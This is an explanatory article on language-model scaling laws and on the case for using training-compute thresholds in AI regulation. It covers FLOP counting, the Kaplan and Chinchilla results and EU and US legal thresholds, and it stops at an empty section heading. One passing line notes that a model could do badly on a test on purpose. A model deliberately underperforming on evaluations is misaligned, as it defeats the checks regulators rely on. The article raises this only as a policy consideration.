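# Scaling laws as the case for measuring AI capability by training compute

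## What training compute is, and the argument that it tracks capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, officials and legislators in the European Union and the United States have used it to decide which models should be subject to extra legal duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting. They set a compute threshold in law, and the duties apply to models whose training compute exceeds it.

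Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is ten trillion trillion.

| Legal text | Where and when | Figure (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union, 2024 | 10^25 | in force |
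| Executive Order 14110 | United States, 2023 | 10^26 | revoked in 2025 |
| SB 1047 | California, 2024 | 10^26 | vetoed |
| SB 53 | California, 2025 | 10^26 | in force |

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. One A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's figure, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

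### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets those numbers. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI study behind much of the later argument, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

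Loss is the model's average error at this guessing game. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the right answer, take the natural logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all T tokens of the text:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. Perplexity is the same quantity on an exponential scale, e^L. In the second example it is 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales. Researchers usually measure loss on text that they kept out of the training data, so that memorised passages do not improve the score. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so any link between loss and useful or dangerous abilities, such as passing exams, writing code or solving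 chemistry problems, needs separate evidence.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text (and sometimes images or audio) from an enormous general dataset. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Using the finished model, called inference, also takes compute, but this isn't counted in the training total.

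Pretraining used to account for almost all training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute used for pretraining and, with the exception of one small robotics model, no more than about 14%. A year later Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), again including Heim, reported in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model for post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. It therefore matters which stages a "training compute" figure includes. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's definition also includes later stages, so two figures for the same model may not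 be comparable.

### Two ways to count

The usual estimate for a language model needs only two inputs, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token the model processes. On the way forward, from input to prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. It then works backwards through the model's layers to find how each part contributed to the error, doing two calculations for every layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs to correct the layer before it. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, which it needs to adjust them. Each calculation takes about 2 more operations per parameter, bringing the total to 6. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper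 on models of Earth-observation data, sets out the sum in this way.

The European Commission (2025) works through several real models in its guidelines for developers, without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

- operations per token: 6 × 3.8 billion = 2.28 × 10^10
- operations in total: 2.28 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Another model on the list has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. So a model with more parameters can use less training compute.

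The formula's main omission is part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in the passage. The omitted part grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts imply that, in the forward step, it is n/(12d) times the part the formula includes, where n is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the model's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent one token. This is small for a wide model and passages of a few thousand tokens. A European Commission footnote on this condition uses the number of parameters where it should use the width, so any modern language model would meet it. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

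Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, can require a much larger correction. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, or the estimate will be several times too high.

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

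Developers know their own utilisation, but outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues cite a range of 20–60%. Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles it, so guessing the wrong precision doubles or halves the estimate. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of this size is small compared with the factor of ten between the legal thresholds, and it changes the outcome only for models close to one of them.

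### The argument in steps

The case for using compute in law has the following shape.

1. Models trained with more compute have lower loss.
2. Models with lower loss perform better on tasks.
3. More capable models can do more harm.
4. So a compute figure can pick out the models that deserve scrutiny.

Heim and Koessler lay out this chain and use it to defend compute thresholds, but they still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of the links is perfect. The correlation weakens with each link. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compute correlates with loss at 0.8, loss with capability at 0.8, and capability with harm at 0.8, and that the errors at each link are unrelated. Compute would then correlate with harm at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

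Premise 1 is the best supported, but it holds only under certain conditions. Heim and Koessler state it for a given model design and training method. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they enlarged the model without adding data, or added data without enlarging the model. More compute therefore has to be used sensibly to improve capability. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model whose size is poorly matched to its data and gain little capability.

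Most of the argument's problems are in premise 2. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* distinguishes performance, meaning loss, from capabilities, meaning the ability to complete concrete tasks. As compute increases, loss falls smoothly, but capabilities improve much less smoothly. Erben and colleagues add that compute partly predicts average scores across many tasks but doesn't reliably predict the score on any single task. This is a problem for regulators, who are usually concerned about a few particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon, rather than a model's average performance.

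Two arguments support Premise 3. First, many abilities are useful to attackers as well as to everyone else. Second, people rely more heavily on more capable models, so failures of those models can do more harm. But the amount of harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. Heim and Koessler also concede that more capable models are in some respects more accurate and robust, which makes certain failures rarer, and that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

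Even if all three premises hold, step 4 does not quite follow, because other measures, including benchmark scores, also rise with capability, and some track it more closely. The advantages of compute are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gives up capability, whereas it is fairly easy to do badly on a test on purpose. Spending also rises with compute. Under optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices, Heim and Koessler put the compute for a 10^25 run at about $7 million and for a 10^26 run at about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect most universities and small firms.

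Heim and Koessler want to use training compute only as an initial filter. Direct tests of the models above the compute threshold would then determine what their developers must do. Wrongly flagging a harmless model is more acceptable in a filter than in a final verdict. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because a model below the threshold may never be tested directly.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

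People who say that compute "tracks" capability may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that compute correlates with capability across existing models. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. Models with the same compute can still vary widely in loss, even when the trend holds over many orders of magnitude. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so the raw correlation overstates the effect of compute.

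A stronger claim is that compute predicts how capable the next, larger model will be, which requires extrapolating beyond any model trained so far. The scaling hypothesis is that the observed relationships will continue to hold. Heim and Koessler call this a prediction, since past data cannot guarantee it. Someone who accepts the correlation could still doubt the forecast because, for instance, developers might run short of good text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that, at current rates of growth, language models will have used up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

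The strongest claim is that a fixed amount of training compute marks a fixed level of capability, so that a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 would be as capable as one trained with the same number in 2023. This would be true only if training methods did not improve. Erben and colleagues point out that they do improve, so a fixed threshold captures increasingly capable models. They also cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used only about 2% of its original training compute. None of this contradicts the weaker claims. In any given year, more compute may well produce predictable gains in capability, even as the capability achievable with 10^25 operations keeps rising.

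Which of the three claims a law needs depends on its purpose. If the law is meant to catch whichever models are currently the most advanced, the correlation is nearly enough, as long as someone keeps raising the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. The largest run in its mid-2026 summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold. A law that imposes precautions before a training run begins also needs the forecast. If the threshold is supposed to represent the same level of danger year after year, the law needs the strongest of the three claims, which is also the least well supported. Erben and colleagues leave the choice of aim to policymakers, but they recommend targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raising the EU threshold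 to 10^26 FLOP, and reviewing it twice a year.

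## How loss falls as compute grows: the 2020 OpenAI scaling laws

The best-known evidence that more compute lowers loss is a set of experiments that OpenAI published in January 2020. Researchers had already found similar patterns for data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of GPU time at the Chinese company Baidu to train models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In each field, error followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the data by a given factor always cut the error by the same percentage.

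Theory had suggested that error should fall at least as fast as the inverse square root of the amount of data, which corresponds to an exponent of at least 0.5. For language models, Hestness and colleagues measured exponents of only 0.06 to 0.09, so these models needed far more data for each improvement. They also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) fitted error as a function of both model size and data, and Kaplan and colleagues then added a law for compute.

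### What OpenAI trained and measured

Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The parameter counts exclude the table that turns each token into numbers, because models of different depths followed a single curve only when its parameters were left out.

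A standard run made 250,000 updates to the parameters and processed about 524,000 tokens per update. That comes to 131 billion tokens, or almost six passes through the full dataset. For the largest model, the formula 6ND gives about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The EU's threshold is more than 8,000 times higher, so applying the 2020 results to models near that threshold means extrapolating across about four powers of ten.

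"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured loss mainly on text held out from the web collection used for training. It also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a general scrape of the web. Loss on these texts was slightly higher, but it fell in step with loss on the original collection, so the gains were not limited to one source.

The network's shape had little effect on loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

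### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each resource, on the condition that the other two were not holding the model back:

- **Parameters:** L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, for models trained almost until their loss stops falling, on plenty of data.
- **Data:** L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, for large models on limited data, where training ends once held-out loss stops improving.
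- **Compute:** L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050, for models of the best size for their compute, with plenty of data.

The paper states compute in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and the last formula converts its constant to single operations. The large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The important numbers are the exponents, which determine how much a given increase in scale lowers loss.

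In the compute law, C is an estimate of the minimum compute each run would have needed with very small batches. Developers process many tokens at once before each update, which saves time but wastes some compute. At the batch size the OpenAI researchers regard as a good compromise between training time and compute, a run uses about twice the minimum. Without the adjustment to minimum compute, the exponent was 0.057.

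To see what 0.050 means, multiply compute by ten. Loss changes by a factor of 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A hundred times the compute multiplies loss by about 0.79. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. The compute formula gives these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 3.73 | | 42 |
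| 10^19 | 2.96 | 0.77 | 19 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 0.61 | 10.5 |
| 10^23 | 1.87 | 0.48 | 6.5 |
| 10^25 | 1.48 | 0.38 | 4.4 |

The rows up to 10^21 lie roughly within the range of the experiments. The last two are extrapolations, and Kaplan and his coauthors would not have believed the 10^25 figure.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the compute law gives

log L = constant − 0.050 × log C

which is the equation of a straight line. On a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount (log-log axes), loss therefore falls in a straight line with a slope of −0.050. The authors tried other curves, such as logarithms, and found that they fitted much worse. The line wasn't perfect: models with a single layer left a visible lump at the bottom end, and the authors excluded them from the fit. Above that, Kaplan and colleagues report that the trend held over about eight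 powers of ten in compute. The data law rests on only a little more than two.

Each hundredfold step in the table lowers loss by less than the step before, yet requires a hundred times as much additional compute. The straight line on such a chart can make these diminishing returns look constant because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Progress over time can also look steady if training compute grows exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the 2020 exponent implies that loss falls by about 8% every year.

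There is also a reason to think that the percentages understate the gains. Loss can't reach zero, because nobody could predict with certainty how every sentence will continue. Many researchers now include this minimum in the formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, does:

L = floor + A × C^(−α)

If the formula includes a floor, the straight line describes only the excess, the loss above that floor. Increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers total loss from 2.64 to 2.35, or by 11%. If the floor is 1.7, a tentative estimate from the 2020 paper, the excess falls by 31%. Kaplan and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the excess might be the more meaningful measure and that even a small fall in it could bring a large improvement in quality.

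### Large models, stopped early

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. Kaplan and colleagues used "compute-efficient training" to mean choosing the model size and training time that give the lowest loss for that compute. Most researchers at the time trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. The paper's formulas implied that this wasted compute, and that developers should stop when loss was still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

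"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares compute-efficient training with training to a more typical stopping point, 2% above the loss the model would eventually reach. To reach the same loss, the efficient run used a model with 2.7 times as many parameters, made 7.7 times fewer updates and needed 65% less compute. This works because larger models learn more from each token. A very large model needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest one to reach the same loss.

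The OpenAI researchers found that the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew roughly as C^0.73, which leaves about C^0.27 for data. The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. With a hundred times the compute, the factors are 29 and 3.5. "Big models may be more important than big data," the researchers wrote. DeepMind's Chinchilla study revised this split in 2022, recommending that parameters and data grow equally fast.

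The mistake about model size weakened the link between compute and loss less than one might expect. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" calculates that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers can therefore choose somewhat smaller models, which are cheaper to run, with little extra training compute. Models much further from the best size need far more. At frontier scale, the 2020 advice would have led to such a large mismatch, because its error grows with every tenfold increase in compute.

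### What the paper did not show

The paper's laws concern loss. Kaplan and colleagues explicitly left open whether lower loss would make models better at useful language tasks.

The laws also describe only one way of building models. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" varied the size and shape of its transformers and tuned some training settings, but kept the basic design, the source of the text and the general method the same. The researchers warned that they might have overlooked other settings that affect scaling. Their formula for the combined effect of model size and data fitted poorly on the smallest datasets, and they did not test techniques that help a model get more out of limited data.

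So a developer can use the laws to predict how much loss will fall if they scale up what they are already doing. But a regulator usually has to compare models from different companies and years, which were built with different recipes. Hestness and colleagues had already found that better designs shift the curve down, which implies that the same compute can produce different losses. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated from small experiments that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more so.

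Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the laws hold, and they admitted that this made it hard to tell when to trust the laws. They did know that the trend had to end somewhere. In the compute formula, loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows, but zero loss would mean predicting text perfectly, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" identifies a point where its laws contradict each other. The data law sets a minimum loss for a given number of tokens. If data grows as slowly as the paper recommends, this minimum falls roughly as C^(−0.03), where C is training compute, while the compute law has loss falling faster, as C^(−0.05). With enough compute, the loss predicted by the compute law drops below the minimum set by the data law.

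"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. It says these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and predicts that the laws will break down at or before the crossing. It also speculates that 1.7 might be close to the lowest possible loss, which a model would reach once it had learned everything reliable that text contains.

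This matters for the legal argument because, even at the top of the paper's range, the crossing comes at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the threshold itself, the paper's formula predicts a loss of 1.48, well below 1.7. The 2020 compute law therefore does not, by the paper's own estimates, extend to models at or above the EU's threshold. The contradiction depends on the paper's advice to increase data slowly, which the Chinchilla study revised, so it gives no reason to think that loss stopped falling at this point. Evidence for what happens there has to come from later work.

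### How far the trend has held

Researchers still find the same kind of curve when they repeat the experiment under controlled conditions. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models with a newer type of text generator. For each of several compute budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes and recorded the lowest loss. For the ordinary models, both this loss and the size of the model that achieved it followed approximate power laws across all the budgets tested.

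The exact numbers from 2020 are not universal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits a separate curve, with a floor, to each family of models. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats any such law as a local description, since slopes can differ between experimental set-ups. To forecast the loss of a planned model, a developer therefore has to fit a new curve to smaller models built in the same way.

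Researchers have made some progress on the missing theory. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks, which are sequences made by hopping at random between connected points in a network. They found scaling laws even when the data had no power-law structure. The experiment tested a common explanation, that scaling laws reflect power laws already present in language, such as the one word frequencies follow. The researchers then trained models on progressively simpler imitations of natural language, and the exponent changed steadily. This suggests that scaling laws are not specific to language and that their steepness depends on what the model has to learn. But the results don't yet provide a way to calculate where a particular trend will end.

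The evidence is much less direct for the largest commercial models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, recounts that headlines in autumn 2024 declared scaling dead. Companies were reportedly gaining too little from larger pretraining runs, and many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reported that larger models had improved less than expected.

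These reports were mostly about whether the next model would be good enough to justify its cost, not whether loss was still on trend. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.050, loss falls by 11% when compute grows tenfold. A company could get that improvement and still decide that it had wasted its money. To show that the law had failed, the sceptics would have needed to compare the new models' losses with the curve from smaller models, but the companies did not publish those losses.

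Some loss curves became public in late 2026. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both were still falling. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's curve to confirm that pretraining was still producing gains, which seems right. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka wanted to see the same data against training FLOP.

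Without that plot, it's hard to say how much of the fall came from compute. OpenAI's curve becomes much steeper in early 2026. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with a series of larger runs. If so, better methods and more compute arrived at almost the same time, and a curve plotted against date can't separate their effects.

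## Chinchilla and the move from parameter counts to FLOP

After 2020, developers mostly built bigger models and trained them on about the same amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. While the number of tokens, D, stayed about the same, the parameter count, N, was a fair stand-in for compute, because 6ND ranked models in the same order as N.

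In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a poor way to use compute. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Like Kaplan's team, they sought the best split between parameters and data for a fixed amount of compute, which they called compute-optimal. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended factors of 5.4 for the model and 1.9 for the text.

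### Three estimates of the best size

The DeepMind researchers first trained each model size for four different lengths of time. They plotted all the loss curves against compute and noted which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. A very small model gains little from extra text, and a very large one uses up the budget before it has processed enough, so the final loss is lowest at a size in between. Across the nine budgets, this best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.51. The exponent for model size was similar on other data, at 0.50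 on a general web scrape and 0.53 on computer code.

Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor set by the unpredictability of text. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training. On a fixed budget N × D is constant, so shrinking one term enlarges the other. The sum is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and if α and β were equal that exponent would be exactly one half. The paper reports 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

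The first two estimates imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which became a rule of thumb. Under this rule, parameter count alone determines training compute, because substituting D = 20N into 6ND gives 120N². A model with 280 billion parameters would need about 10^25 FLOP, which is also the EU's threshold. If every developer followed the rule, a parameter threshold could cover the same models as a FLOP threshold, but developers choose very different ratios of tokens to parameters, so parameter counts fail as a measure.

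### Gopher against Chinchilla

By these estimates, the optimal model size for Gopher's compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The paper treats these as the same budget. The following table shows the fitted formula's results for both models and the two other large models of the period.

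| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

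Gopher's size term was tiny, so adding parameters could hardly lower its loss, while its data term was five times as large. Chinchilla used 17% more compute, but that explains little of the gap. Using the extra compute to train Gopher on more text would have lowered its predicted loss by only about 0.01. To match Chinchilla, Gopher would have needed about 750 billion tokens and roughly twice Chinchilla's compute.

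Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on tasks such as MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. These were strong results in 2022 but are far below what current models reach. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

The comparison is imperfect. DeepMind also changed the method for updating parameters and slightly changed how it cut text into tokens. Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on text-prediction tests than on MMLU and similar tasks. These were also the only two comparable runs at that scale. But a smaller test supports the same conclusion. At 10^21 FLOP, the team trained one model of about the size the 2020 paper recommended (4.7 billion parameters) and one of about the size their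 own method recommended (2.8 billion), and the smaller one ended with lower loss.

Chinchilla, the best of the four models, ranks last by parameter count. It ranks second by training compute, behind Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 46% more. But Chinchilla beat that model on all but one of the common-sense tests for which both had scores. So compute is a better measure than parameter count, but it can't show whether a developer used it well.

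### Why the 2020 and 2022 advice differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model, so when they judged a model partway through, its learning rate was still high, which made its loss higher than necessary.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 set-up with models of up to 901 million parameters, then corrected its features step by step. The exponent in the table measures how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan's figure was 0.88 before the batch-size adjustment lowered it to 0.73.

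| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's operations | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

DeepMind's explanation accounts for only 0.03 of the difference. The last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token, mattered much more. Kaplan and colleagues had not included this layer in their operation counts. According to Porian and colleagues, leaving it out misses about 10% of the operations in their larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The 2020 warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises, was so long that small models reached their best stopping point before it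 ended.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. It generated artificial training curves from Chinchilla's formula, then analysed them using Kaplan's small model sizes and way of counting parameters. The resulting exponent was close to 0.73.

This dispute matters little for a compute threshold, because both teams agreed that more compute lowers loss and disagreed about how to divide it between model size and training data. But a counting choice that barely affects the results for large models distorted the trend among small ones, and the resulting advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Anyone who sets a threshold for future models by extrapolating from small experiments could be misled in the same way.

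### Faults in the fitted formula

Hoffmann's third estimate also had problems. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 usable data points from a published chart, reading compute and model size from each dot's position and loss from its colour.

The published formula fitted these points badly. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20, the ratio its other two methods supported. The paper also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

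There were two causes. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds trivial but inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. With these constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97. The gap is about half as wide as before, but the order is the same.

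The error would have mattered to anyone converting a parameter threshold into a compute threshold. For a compute-optimal 280-billion-parameter model, Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, while their faulty third method gives 3.5 × 10^25, well above it.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the models' parameter counts and found that Chinchilla's key results withstood sizable distortions, though systematic errors could make the best ratio of training tokens to parameters drift as compute grows. The ratio of 20 is less certain than the principle that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Other teams have found higher and lower ratios, and some attribute the differences to better data or newer model designs. Hoffmann and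 colleagues also saw signs that the best models at very large compute budgets might be smaller than their own rule suggested.

### Parameter counts in law

Policymakers kept using parameter counts after Chinchilla. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by dangerous abilities and partly by size, requiring that it "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". Read literally, this excluded a model with five billion parameters, however much text its developer trained it on and however dangerous it was. The order's interim reporting rule used compute instead, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A later report by NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Department of Commerce, pointed out that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without the size requirement. The parameter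 wording lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act still uses a parameter count in recital 98, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it. The recital covers general-purpose models, a much broader group than the systemic-risk models that the 10^25 FLOP threshold identifies. It treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data, using a method in which the data itself supplies the right answers, as in next-token prediction. In December 2024, the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* still quoted this recital to explain which models the rules cover.

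The Commission switched to a compute threshold the following year. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft suggested 10^22 FLOP. The final version, from July 2025, raised this to 10^23. The Commission explains that the draft had relied partly on small models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. It decided that the Act was not meant for such models and dropped them from its list of examples.

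Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. The criterion is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

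The Commission prefers compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, so one threshold can replace two. Gopher and Chinchilla are the obvious evidence for this, but the guidelines don't mention them. Neither the section that sets the criterion nor the annex on counting operations cites Hoffmann and colleagues, though the annex cites Kaplan and colleagues for the formula 6ND. Recital 98 and the order's definition cite no scientific sources.

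Governance papers had made the same move in more general terms. Heim and Koessler describe combined growth in data and parameters as growth in training compute, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* links all three to capability through scaling laws. It is therefore reasonable to say that Chinchilla supports the switch from parameters to FLOP. That it caused the switch in law is an inference.

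### When the same compute buys different models

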